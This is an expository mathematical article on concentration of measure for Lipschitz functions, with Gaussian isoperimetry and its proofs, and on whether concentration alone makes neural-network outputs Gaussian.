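# Concentration of measure for Lipschitz functions, and whether it makes the outputs of smooth networks Gaussian

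## What is a Lipschitz function, and what would it mean for a network's outputs to be Gaussian?

In probability theory, concentration of measure means that, for many high-dimensional distributions, a function that changes slowly with its input takes nearly the same value at almost every random input. Paul Lévy found the first example, on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and Vitali Milman made it a general tool of geometry in the early 1970s. Researchers now also use it in compressed sensing, information theory and part of the theory of neural networks.

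Concentration of measure is relevant to networks because a network is a function of a high-dimensional input. If you feed a trained network many inputs and plot one of its output numbers as a histogram, the result often resembles the bell curve of a normal (or Gaussian) distribution. Concentration of measure seems to explain this, since its inequalities contain the same exponential of a square as the bell curve. Judging that explanation requires exact meanings for "smooth" and "Gaussian".

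### Lipschitz functions

"Smooth" here means Lipschitz. A function f from d-dimensional space to the real numbers is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. It works as a speed limit: move the input by a distance of 1 and the output moves by at most L. For a differentiable function, L is the greatest length that the gradient reaches (or approaches) anywhere. The definition also allows kinks. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone, has a kink at zero and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

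On d-dimensional space, the first coordinate, f(x) = x₁, has Lipschitz constant L = 1, because two points differ in any one coordinate by at most the distance between them. The average of the coordinates has L = 1/√d, which is much smaller when d is large. Raising every coordinate by 1 moves the point a distance √d but raises the average by only 1, and no other move of that length changes the average more. The distance from the origin, ‖x‖, has L = 1 by the triangle inequality, since a step of length 1 changes it by at most 1. But the squared distance ‖x‖² is not Lipschitz, because it gets steeper without limit as x moves away from the origin.

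A fully connected network is a chain of such functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b (the biases), and an activation function σ, such as ReLU, then acts on every coordinate separately. With three layers,

f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Lipschitz constants multiply along a chain. If h is L₁-Lipschitz and g is L₂-Lipschitz, then g(h(x)) and g(h(y)) differ by at most L₂ times the distance between h(x) and h(y), and so by at most L₁L₂‖x − y‖. Speicher (2023), in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Analysis*, also checks that an activation function keeps its constant when it acts coordinate by coordinate, so a layer of ReLUs contributes a factor of 1. The biases cancel when one subtracts f(y) from f(x). That leaves the matrices. The most that a matrix can stretch a unit vector is its operator norm, ‖W‖, and this is the Lipschitz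 constant of multiplication by W. Hence

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₃‖,

and likewise for any number of layers. As Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data…*, the other standard parts of an image network fit the same scheme. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, has constant 1. A residual block, which adds its input back to its output, has at most 1 plus the product of the constants inside it.

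The product of the layers' operator norms is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and it can be loose. Suppose W₁ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while W₂ halves the first and doubles the second. Each matrix has operator norm 2, so the bound for W₂ ReLU(W₁x) is 4. But W₂ undoes the scaling by W₁, so the function is just ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. For ten layers of norm 2, the bound is 1,024, even if the true constant is much smaller. We therefore need to measure how steep trained networks are.

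### The standard Gaussian vector

The simplest random input is the standard Gaussian vector, which has d independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the distribution is the same in every direction.

If t is one coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, t² has mean 1 and t⁴ has mean 3, so t² has variance 3 − 1 = 2. The squared length is a sum of d independent copies of t², so it has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 10,000, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is √20,000, about 141. Near 10,000, a change of s in the squared length changes the length by about s/200, so the length is about 100, with a standard deviation of 141/200, or about 0.7. More than 99 percent of such vectors have lengths between 98 and 102, even though the density is highest at the origin. The typical length grows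 with d, but the standard deviation stays about the same. With d = 100, the length would be about 10 and the standard deviation still about 0.7.

That is concentration at work on one Lipschitz function, the distance from the origin. The general theorem, in the form Speicher gives, is that for any L-Lipschitz f and a standard Gaussian vector x, the probability that f(x) lies α or more away from its mean is at most

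2 exp(−α² / 2L²).

The dimension d does not appear in the bound. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the result as one about functions that are stable in their input.

"Nearly constant" here means that the function varies little compared with what its Lipschitz constant L allows. Two independent standard Gaussian vectors in 10,000 dimensions lie about 141 apart, so a function with L = 1 could take values 141 apart at them, but by the theorem the chance that it differs from its mean by more than 5 is below one in 100,000. Its variation need not shrink in absolute terms as the dimension grows, since the first coordinate, x₁, varies exactly as much in 10,000 dimensions as in one.

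### The informal argument

The explanation of bell-shaped outputs is then that a network's inputs are high-dimensional and smooth functions of high-dimensional inputs concentrate, so the outputs look Gaussian.

Researchers have published more careful arguments of this kind. Seddik and colleagues began with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to turn random Gaussian noise into realistic images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is a chain of Lipschitz maps applied to a standard Gaussian vector, so every Lipschitz function of its images concentrates, provided the overall Lipschitz constant stays bounded. The same holds for features that another network extracts from the images. Seddik and colleagues concluded from this that the features "behave as Gaussian mixtures", as if each class of image had its own normal distribution.

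Their theorem is narrower than that phrase. It concerns the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of data points. As the number of points and the dimension grow together, the matrix's eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors come to depend only on the means and covariances of the classes. In the experiment, they computed features of 1,500 generated pictures of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers with three standard image networks, and the spectrum matched that of a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances. Real photographs gave the same agreement. Matching spectra are a strong result about methods that work through the Gram matrix, but they do not show what the histogram of a single feature looks like.

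Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, retell this line of work in an appendix and call it "more informal". If a random vector has identity covariance and its Lipschitz functions concentrate, then its length is nearly constant, because length is itself a Lipschitz function. A separate theorem of Sergey Bobkov shows that, for a vector of nearly constant length, the projection onto most directions is close to normal. The "therefore" in the informal argument thus relies on an unstated second theorem, which covers one-dimensional projections in most directions, not smooth functions in general. Its proof does not identify the good directions, and Dandi and colleagues describe identifying them as an open problem. In their own main theorem, they assume that the projections are normal and call this the crucial assumption.

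Dandi and colleagues cite estimates that the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, vary along only about 15 independent dimensions, and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, along about 35. If we model such images as a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise, the noise has about 15 or 35 coordinates. The concentration bound still holds, because it does not depend on the number of coordinates. But for any argument that needs many small independent contributions, far fewer are available than the pixel count suggests.

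*Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning, with a slightly relaxed form of concentration, to images from diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture through many small denoising steps. The paper aims to explain why simple classifiers trained on such images have the same test error as classifiers trained on a matching Gaussian mixture.

### What "Gaussian" could mean

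At least four claims hide under the word.

The weakest is that the outputs vary little. This concerns the standard deviation alone.

The next claim is that the outputs have light tails, meaning that they are sub-Gaussian. A random variable with mean 0 is sub-Gaussian if, for some constant c, the probability that it is α or more away from 0 is at most 2 exp(−α²/c) for every α. The concentration theorem gives this bound for f(x) minus its mean. But, as Speicher notes, every bounded variable meets this condition. That includes a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whose histogram is two spikes.

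Light tails are easily confused with a normal shape. *Classifying the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions* (2024) credits Michel Talagrand with describing concentration as a matter of tail behaviour that generalises the central limit theorem. That is fair for the tails, but the central limit theorem also determines the middle of the distribution, for sums of many small independent terms. Concentration applies to a far wider class of functions but gives only an upper bound on the tails.

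A network's output is approximately Gaussian if subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives a distribution close to a standard normal. This shape doesn't depend on the size of the spread. Multiplying the network's last weight matrix by 1,000 makes the outputs spread 1,000 times as widely but leaves the shape of their histogram unchanged. Dividing the coin flip by 1,000 makes it nearly constant, but its distribution still has two spikes. Proofs in this area also treat spread and shape separately. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) describes the usual ingredients as a law of large numbers, which makes certain averages converge, and a central limit theorem, which gives the normal shape.

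Last, several outputs may be jointly normal, which is stronger than each being normal on its own because every weighted sum of them must also be normal. Let X be standard normal, and let Y equal X or −X with equal probability, independently of X. Both are normal, but X + Y is not, because it is zero half the time. A network with a thousand outputs can likewise fail to be jointly normal even if the histogram of each output looks perfectly normal. *Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings* (2026) makes an intermediate assumption, that any fixed handful of coordinates is approximately jointly normal. It does not assume this of the full vector, and it treats near-constant length as a separate condition.

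Some authors instead mean that replacing the data with Gaussian data would leave a model's performance unchanged. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) calls this performance universality, and criticizes the literature for using "universality" in several inequivalent ways.

### Where the randomness comes from

For a network's outputs to have a distribution, something must vary, and there are three candidates. We can fix the weights and draw inputs at random, as when a trained network processes a stream of data. We can fix an input and draw the weights at random, as at the start of training. Or we can fix the data distribution and project it onto a randomly drawn direction.

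A single linear unit with output w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where each coordinate of x is +1 or −1, shows how different these are.

For any fixed x, if we draw the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, the output is exactly standard normal, because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is normal. This does not depend on the distribution of the inputs.

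Now fix w and let the coordinates of x be independent coin flips. If w puts all its weight on the first coordinate, the output is a coin flip, in any dimension. If w spreads its weight evenly, the output is a sum of many small independent terms, and the central limit theorem makes it nearly normal. A random direction almost always spreads its weight widely enough for this to happen, which is a simple case of Bobkov's result. But trained weights are not random directions, and a unit that has learned to detect one feature may well be an exception.

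There are many results about networks with random weights, and they can be quite precise. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that a network's outputs approach a standard normal distribution over its random weights, as width and depth grow at a suitable rate, if the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on standard normal inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not. These results do not directly describe the histogram of outputs from a single trained network, where the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary.

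### How close is close?

Saying how close a distribution is to normal requires a measure of the distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcomes. For example, suppose a loaded die shows a six with probability 1/4 and each other face with probability 3/20. A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, so the gap for that event is 1/12. Adding any other face to the event narrows the gap, so the total variation distance between the two dice is 1/12, or about 0.083.

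For example, the continuous uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is at a distance of about 0.20 from the standard normal. The probability of any event differs by at most 20 percentage points between the two, even though one has a flat histogram and the other a bell-shaped one.

Total variation is a strict distance. The sum of 10,000 coin flips, rescaled to variance 1, has a histogram indistinguishable by eye from a bell curve, but its total variation distance from the normal is 1, because the sum can take only 10,001 values and a normal variable equals one of them with probability zero. For this reason, many theorems instead use the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities of falling at or below the same threshold. For the 10,000 flips it is about 0.004. A small total variation distance always implies a small Kolmogorov distance, but the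 coin flips show that the converse is false. Bobkov's theorem, as Dandi and colleagues state it, uses the Kolmogorov distance, while *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* bounds both distances for random networks with one hidden layer.

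## Why are Lipschitz functions nearly constant in high dimensions?

If a set holds at least half the probability of a high-dimensional Gaussian or spherical distribution, nearly all other points lie a short distance from it, whatever its shape. The set where a function f is at most its median is one such set. If f is L-Lipschitz, it rises by at most L per unit of distance, so it can't be far above its median at any point near that set. The same argument, applied to the set where f is at least its median, limits how far f can fall below it. Therefore f is close to its median at nearly all points.

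That distance depends on which sets of probability 1/2 have the least probability near them. This isoperimetric problem has an exact solution on the sphere and for the standard Gaussian vector.

### Lévy's inequality on the sphere

Of all regions of the plane with the same area, the disc has the shortest boundary. Ledoux (1994), in *Isoperimetry and Gaussian Analysis*, also gives a form of this classical inequality that doesn't mention boundaries. Enlarging a set by r means adding every point within distance r of it. Among all sets of a given volume, the ball gains the least volume when enlarged by r, for every r.

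Among sets that cover the same fraction of a sphere's surface, caps grow the least when enlarged. A cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a plane (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), and a half-sphere is the cap that covers exactly half. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, if a set A and a cap C cover the same fraction of the sphere, then for every distance r along the surface, A enlarged by r covers at least as large a fraction as C enlarged by r. Erhard Schmidt proved the same theorem independently in the 1940s.

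Among sets of probability 1/2, a half-sphere, say the points with x₁ ≤ 0, therefore grows least when enlarged. Enlarging it by a small r adds a thin band on the other side of the equator. On a globe of radius 1 in three dimensions, an enlargement of 0.05 adds only about 2.5 percent of the surface. In 10,000 dimensions, the enlarged half-sphere covers nearly the whole sphere.

Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, gives a short calculation of this. Let x be a uniformly random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. If |x₁| is at least s, then x₁² + x₂² is at least s², so the other d − 2 coordinates have a squared length of at most 1 − s². Those d − 2 coordinates together form a uniformly random point of the solid unit ball in d − 2 dimensions, a fact that goes back to Archimedes for the ordinary sphere. Shrinking a ball to a fraction ρ of its radius multiplies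 its volume by ρ raised to the power d − 2. Hence

P(|x₁| ≥ s) ≤ (1 − s²)^((d−2)/2).

For d = 10,000 and s = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.9975 to the power 4,999, or about 3.7 in a million. Half of that bound applies to each side of the equator, so enlarging a half-sphere by 0.05 leaves out less than two millionths of the sphere. By Lévy's inequality, any other set that covers half the sphere leaves out no more than this when enlarged by 0.05.

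Full proofs of Lévy's inequality are delicate, but a cruder version has a short proof, due to Gromov and Milman, which Klartag also presents. Let A cover half the sphere, and let B be the set of all points at straight-line distance ε or more from A. Because any point in A is at least ε from any point in B, their midpoint lies inside the sphere, at a squared distance from the centre of at most 1 − ε²/4. All the midpoints therefore fit in a slightly smaller ball, which in high dimensions has only a tiny fraction of the full ball's volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a basic result of convex geometry, the volume of the set of midpoints is at least the geometric mean of the volumes of A and B, so B must be tiny. (A and B are surfaces with no volume, so the proof first thickens each into a shell of depth 1/d.) For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this argument limits B to about 1 percent of the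 sphere. That is far worse than two in a million, but the bound still shrinks exponentially as d grows.

### The Gaussian version

Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson in 1974, and Christer Borell independently in 1975, proved the corresponding inequality for the standard Gaussian vector. The extremal sets are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane. Write Φ for the distribution function of a standard normal variable, so that Φ(a) is the probability that the variable is at most a. The half-space x₁ ≤ a has probability Φ(a), and enlarging it by r gives the half-space x₁ ≤ a + r. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is therefore:

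if P(A) = Φ(a), then P(A enlarged by r) ≥ Φ(a + r) for every r ≥ 0.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in d dimensions can be derived from Lévy's inequality on a sphere of radius √D in D dimensions, where D is much larger than d. As D grows, the distribution of the first d coordinates of a uniformly random point on this sphere approaches that of a standard Gaussian vector. Ledoux gives an argument for this that he learned from Jan Rosiński. If D independent standard normal numbers are rescaled so that the vector they form has length exactly √D, the result is a uniformly random point on the sphere. The vector's length was already close to √D, so the rescaling hardly changes the first d numbers, which were normal to begin with. To prove the inequality for a set A in d dimensions, one applies Lévy's inequality to the points of the sphere whose first d coordinates lie in A, and lets D go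 to infinity. The caps in Lévy's inequality become half-spaces in the limit.

Mathematicians call this limit Poincaré's lemma, apparently in error. Klartag recounts that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman looked for it in Henri Poincaré's writings without success, but found it in a 1914 book by Émile Borel, in connection with the kinetic theory of gases.

Three sets of probability 1/2 illustrate the inequality. Enlarging a half-space by 1 raises its probability to Φ(1), about 0.84. The strip of points with |x₁| at most 0.674 can grow on both sides, so enlarging it by 1 raises its probability to 0.91. In 10,000 dimensions, a ball around the origin with probability 1/2 has a radius of about 100. The length of a standard Gaussian vector has a standard deviation of only 0.7, so enlarging the ball by 1 raises its probability to about 0.92.

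Small sets grow quickly too. A set of probability 1 percent has a = −2.33, so enlarging it by 4.65 raises its probability to at least 99 percent. In 10,000 dimensions, two random points are typically 141 apart, but at least 99 percent of all points lie within 4.65 of any such set.

### From sets to functions

Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, let x be a standard Gaussian vector, and let M be a median of f(x). Let A be the set of points where f is at most M. By the definition of a median, x lies in A with probability at least 1/2, which is Φ(0).

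Enlarge A by r. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged set has probability at least Φ(r). Every point x in it lies within r of some point y in A, and so

f(x) ≤ f(y) + L‖x − y‖ ≤ M + Lr.

Thus f(x) is at most M + Lr with probability at least Φ(r). Setting α = Lr gives the tail bound

P(f(x) ≥ M + α) ≤ 1 − Φ(α/L).

(The argument first gives this bound for f(x) > M + α, and it extends to f(x) ≥ M + α because Φ is continuous.) Since −f has the same Lipschitz constant, the same bound holds for the probability that f(x) is at least α below the median. Adding the two bounds shows that f(x) differs from its median by α or more with probability at most exp(−α²/2L²).

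The right-hand side is the upper tail of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation L. So the chance that f exceeds its median by at least L is at most 16 percent, by at least 2L at most 2.3 percent, and by at least 3L at most 0.13 percent. No better bound can hold for all functions with Lipschitz constant L, because f(x) = Lx₁ reaches this one for every α.

The theorem usually bounds deviations from the mean rather than the median, but the two are close. Only values above the median can raise the mean above it, and integrating the tail bound over α > 0 shows that they raise it by at most L/√(2π), or about 0.4L. Likewise, values below the median lower the mean by at most the same amount.

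Concentration of Lipschitz functions also implies that sets of probability 1/2 grow rapidly when enlarged. The distance from x to a set A is a Lipschitz function of x, with constant 1. If A has probability at least 1/2, the median of that distance is 0, so a tail bound for the distance also bounds the probability outside an enlargement of A. The two properties are therefore equivalent up to constants. Relying on this equivalence, Ledoux proves the bound for functions directly and uses it in nearly all his applications instead of the exact isoperimetric inequality, which is harder to prove.

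### Two scalings

On the unit sphere, the same steps give a bound in which the dimension does appear. With f defined on the unit sphere in d dimensions and M its median, Ledoux obtains

P(|f(x) − M| ≥ α) ≤ 2 exp(−(d − 2)α²/2L²).

If L = 1, d = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the exponent is 9,998 × 0.0025 / 2, or about 12.5, and the bound is about 7.5 in a million. For a single coordinate, the true probability of a deviation of 0.05 is even smaller, about six in ten million. The Lipschitz condition still allows f to vary by 2, the distance between opposite points of the sphere. The high dimension is essential. For the same deviation, the bound is 0.57 in 1,000 dimensions, and in 100 dimensions it is greater than 1 and so gives no information.

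The Gaussian bound, by contrast, doesn't improve as the dimension grows, but Lipschitz functions still become more nearly constant relative to the typical distance between points, as they do on the sphere. Two random points on the unit sphere are about √2 apart in any high dimension, while two standard Gaussian vectors are about √(2d) apart. The table compares these distances with the standard deviation of one coordinate, x₁, which has Lipschitz constant 1 in both settings.

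| Dimension d | Typical distance, unit sphere | Spread of x₁, unit sphere | Typical distance, Gaussian | Spread of x₁, Gaussian | Spread divided by distance, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 14 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 141 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 0.001 | 1,414 | 1 | 0.0007 |

For both the sphere and the Gaussian vector, the ratio of the function's fluctuations to the typical distance between points falls like 1/√d. On the sphere the fluctuations shrink while the distances stay fixed, and for the Gaussian vector the distances grow while the fluctuations stay fixed.

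The Gaussian bound also leads to the one for the sphere. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant 1, and let x be a standard Gaussian vector. The length of x is close to √d, so x/√d lies very near the unit sphere. Moving x by 1 moves x/√d by only 1/√d, so f(x/√d) has Lipschitz constant 1/√d as a function of x. Putting L = 1/√d into the Gaussian theorem gives the bound 2 exp(−dα²/2), which is again about 7.5 in a million for d = 10,000 and α = 0.05.

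Mikhail Gromov described the same effect with a quantity called the observable diameter, which Ledoux presents in his slides *The concentration of measure phenomenon*. It is defined by choosing a tiny probability to ignore, such as one in 10 billion. Each function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a shortest interval that contains its value except with that probability, and the observable diameter is the length of the longest of these intervals over all such functions. For the standard Gaussian vector, it is about 13 in every dimension, because the coordinate x₁ is the worst case and stays within 6.5 of zero except with that probability. On the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions, it is about 0.13. Someone who could observe either space only through these functions would take it to be this small, even though typical points in 10,000 dimensions are about 141 apart for the Gaussian and 1.4 apart on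 the sphere.

A function of a standard Gaussian vector is therefore nearly constant in absolute terms only if its Lipschitz constant L is small, as it is for the average of the coordinates but not for x₁. Talagrand's informal version of the principle, quoted by Speicher, requires that the output not depend too much on any one of the independent variables.

### From Lévy to Ledoux

Borel observed in 1914 that almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies near the hyperplane through its centre perpendicular to its main diagonal, which is a geometric form of the law of large numbers. This is concentration for one function, the average of the coordinates. Lévy extended concentration to every continuous function on the sphere. Ledoux dates this step to 1919 in his slides, while Milman dates it to 1922.

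The idea had little wider influence until about 1970, when Milman used it in a new proof of a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky. Ledoux calls this proof the "real birth" of measure concentration. The theorem is that every convex body in d dimensions that is symmetric about its centre has a nearly ellipsoidal slice through the centre, with dimension at least proportional to log d. Milman's proof first uses a linear change of coordinates to put the body in a suitable position, which is why the theorem has ellipsoids. It then measures the size of a vector x by how much one must scale the body for its surface to pass through x. This size is a Lipschitz function on the sphere, so it is nearly the same at most points. A random slice of low enough dimension probably misses the exceptional points, and the body is nearly round on that slice. Even a cube has such slices, though log d is the best possible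 order for their dimension. For the body in which the absolute values of the coordinates add up to at most 1, the slices can have a dimension proportional to d.

In *A Topological Application of the Isoperimetric Inequality* (1983), Gromov and Milman used concentration to prove fixed-point theorems, and found a way to prove it on curved spaces without solving the isoperimetric problem. Talagrand extended the subject to products of arbitrary probability spaces, using induction on the number of coordinates. In 1996 he described the idea of concentration, which he credited to Milman, as "arguably one of the great ideas of analysis in our times". Ledoux, who wrote a book with Talagrand in 1991 and a monograph on concentration in 2001, developed proofs that work directly with a function and its gradient.

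### The Poincaré inequality

The simplest inequality of this kind bounds the variance. Klartag (2024), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, traces it to work that Poincaré published between 1892 and 1896. For a standard Gaussian vector x and any smooth function f, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality is

Var f(x) ≤ E‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient and E denotes the mean. In other words, the Poincaré constant of the standard Gaussian vector, the smallest number that can multiply the right-hand side, is 1 in every dimension. If f has Lipschitz constant L, its gradient is never longer than L, so its variance is at most L² and its standard deviation at most L.

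The variance bound is exact for linear functions. For the length ‖x‖, the gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, so the bound is 1, but the true variance in high dimensions is about 1/2.

The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of f by its mean squared gradient, while the Lipschitz bound uses the largest slope, so the Poincaré bound is tighter for functions that are steep only in some places. For example, ReLU(x₁) has slope 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the Poincaré inequality bounds its variance by 1/2. The true variance is 0.34, and the Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 1. The Poincaré inequality also applies to the squared length ‖x‖², which is not Lipschitz. Its gradient is 2x, which has a mean squared length of 4d, so the bound is twice the true variance of 2d.

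Klartag's 2026 lectures show that the Poincaré constant of the unit sphere is 1/(d − 1). A function on the sphere with Lipschitz constant 1 therefore has a standard deviation of at most about 1/√d, which is the same scaling as before.

But a bound on the variance limits the probability of rare events much less tightly than the exponential bound does. By Chebyshev's inequality, a variable lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k², so a deviation of 5L or more has probability at most 4 percent. The concentration theorem lowers that limit to less than one in 100,000.

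Applying the Poincaré inequality to other functions besides f gives better tail bounds, but not Gaussian ones. Gromov and Milman did this on compact curved spaces, where the reciprocal of the Poincaré constant is the lowest non-zero eigenvalue λ of the Laplacian. They bounded the fraction of the space outside a set enlarged by a distance r. Their bound is proportional to exp(−c√λ r), where c = log(3/2) ≈ 0.41, so the exponent contains r rather than r². For the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions, λ is 9,999, and at r = 0.05 the bound is about 10 percent, while an enlarged half-sphere misses less than two millionths of the sphere. The Poincaré inequality thus explains why Lipschitz functions vary little, but getting r² in the exponent takes a stronger argument.

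### A proof of the exponential bound

Ledoux proves the exponential bound by gradually replacing the input with fresh noise and tracking how f changes. For a number s ≥ 0, define

f_s(x) = E f(e^(−s) x + √(1 − e^(−2s)) y),

where x is fixed and the mean is over an independent standard Gaussian vector y. At s = 0 there is no noise and f_s is f. As s grows, x matters less and less, and f_s approaches the constant E f. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so when x is also random, the mixture is again a standard Gaussian vector. The mean of f_s is therefore the same for all s.

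Two facts make the proof work. As x has the weight e^(−s) in the mixture, the gradient of f_s is e^(−s) times an average of gradients of f. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the gradient of f_s is therefore at most e^(−s)L long. Also, for any smooth function φ of one variable,

d/ds E φ(f_s(x)) = −E[ φ″(f_s(x)) ‖∇f_s(x)‖² ].

This follows from integration by parts, which for a standard normal variable z takes the form E[z g(z)] = E[g′(z)].

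Choosing φ(u) = u² proves the Poincaré inequality. The second derivative of u² is 2, so the variance of f_s falls at the rate 2E‖∇f_s‖², which is at most 2e^(−2s) E‖∇f‖². The variance falls from Var f to 0, and the integral of 2e^(−2s) from 0 to infinity is 1, so Var f is at most E‖∇f‖².

For the exponential bound, subtract the mean from f so that E f = 0, and choose φ(u) = exp(λu) for a number λ > 0. Let G(s) be the mean of exp(λf_s). As φ″ is λ² times φ,

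−G′(s) = λ² E[ ‖∇f_s‖² exp(λf_s) ] ≤ λ²L² e^(−2s) G(s).

So the logarithm of G falls at a rate of at most λ²L²e^(−2s), and its total fall is at most λ²L²/2. In the limit f_s is 0, so G is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Therefore

E exp(λf(x)) ≤ exp(λ²L²/2).

The right-hand side is the mean of exp(λZ) for a normal variable Z with mean 0 and variance L². Markov's inequality turns this into a tail bound, since a positive variable reaches a value K with probability at most its mean divided by K. For λ > 0, f(x) ≥ α is the same event as exp(λf(x)) ≥ exp(λα), so it has probability at most exp(λ²L²/2 − λα). Choosing λ = α/L² minimizes this bound and gives exp(−α²/2L²). Adding the same bound for −f gives the theorem with its factor of 2.

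Speicher works through another proof, by Bernard Maurey and Gilles Pisier, which replaces the gradual noise with a rotation. For two independent standard Gaussian vectors x and y, the path cos(θ)y + sin(θ)x leads from y to x as θ goes from 0 to π/2. At every θ, the position and velocity along the path are independent standard Gaussian vectors. The change in f along the path is the sum of many gradient-times-velocity terms, each of which is normal with a standard deviation of at most L once the position is fixed. This proof gives the weaker bound exp(−2α²/(π²L²)). For a deviation of 5L, the bound is about 0.6 percent on each side, compared with about four in a million with the sharp constant.

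A third proof, by Ildar Ibragimov, Sudakov and Tsirelson, uses Brownian motion, the continuous random path whose position at time t is normal with variance t. A Brownian path in d dimensions that starts at the origin and runs for one unit of time ends at a standard Gaussian vector x. The expected value of f(x) given the path so far starts at E f and ends at f(x). In between, it moves like a one-dimensional Brownian motion whose clock runs at a varying speed, equal to the squared gradient length of a smoothed version of f. That speed is never more than L², so at most L² of clock time passes. For f(x) to exceed its mean by α, the one-dimensional motion must rise by α by clock time L², which has probability 2(1 − Φ(α/L)). This is at most exp(−α²/2L²).

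If τ is the same for every path, f(x) is exactly normal with variance τ. This happens for f(x) = x₁, whose gradient is constant, so τ = 1 on every path. A Lipschitz condition only guarantees that τ is at most L², and for a nonlinear function τ generally differs from path to path.

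## Does concentration by itself make the output distribution Gaussian?

Concentration does not by itself make the output distribution Gaussian. For a single output, it is equivalent to a limit on how much a function can stretch one normal variable. Let x be a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, let f have Lipschitz constant L, and let Z be a standard normal variable. Then f(x) has the same distribution as T(Z), where T is a function of one variable that never decreases and never rises by more than L per unit. If T is a straight line, f(x) is normal. But the Lipschitz condition only limits how steep T is, so T can stretch Z unevenly and make the distribution of f(x) far from normal.

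### Reducing the output to one normal variable

T matches the percentiles of Z with those of f(x). For each number z, let T(z) be the smallest t for which P(f(x) ≤ t) is at least Φ(z). Then T(0) is a median of f(x), and T(1) is roughly its 84th percentile, since Φ(1) is about 0.84. Because Φ(Z) is uniform between 0 and 1, T(Z) is the value of f(x) at a uniformly random percentile, so it has the same distribution as f(x).

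T never decreases, by construction. To bound its slope, repeat the argument that gave the tail bound, with T(z) in place of the median. The set of inputs where f is at most T(z) has probability at least Φ(z), so

P(f(x) ≤ T(z) + Lr) ≥ Φ(z + r),

and by the definition of T this means T(z + r) ≤ T(z) + Lr.

This description of f(x) is equivalent to the isoperimetric inequality, as Bobkov (2002) points out in *Localization proof of the Bakry–Ledoux isoperimetric inequality and some applications*. To derive the inequality from the description, take a closed set A of probability Φ(a) and let f be the distance to A, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The distance is 0 with probability Φ(a), so T(z) is 0 up to z = a and at most z − a afterwards. The distance is therefore at most r with probability at least Φ(a + r), which is the isoperimetric inequality.

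### What the increasing map rules out

Since T(z) is at most T(0) + Lz for positive z, the tail bound from the previous section follows. The map also limits the distance between any two percentiles. For example, the middle half of the outputs spans at most 1.35L, because the middle half of a standard normal variable spans 1.35. A network with a finite Lipschitz constant therefore can't turn Gaussian noise into heavy-tailed data. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) applies the isoperimetric inequality to generative networks in this way.

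T is continuous, so the possible values of f(x) fill an interval. This excludes the coin flip, which is sub-Gaussian but takes only two values. The distribution can still have two tall peaks with low density between them if L is large enough, and a later section gives the required size.

The map also gives a lower bound on the density. Where T has slope T′(z), it spreads the probability near z over an interval T′(z) times as long, so the density of f(x) at T(z) is φ(z)/T′(z), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope is at most L. At the output with a fraction p of the distribution below it, the density is therefore at least

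φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / L.

The bound is about 0.40/L at the median and 0.18/L at the 10th percentile, which are the densities of a normal variable with standard deviation L at the same percentiles. Emanuel Milman (2015), in *Spectral Estimates, Contractions and Hypercontractivity*, shows that the best Lipschitz constant for T is the smallest L for which this bound holds at every p. So for a distribution with a positive density on the whole line, T is L-Lipschitz exactly when the bound holds at every p.

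There is no matching upper bound. Where T is flat, the output has a spike: ReLU(x₁) equals exactly 0 half the time.

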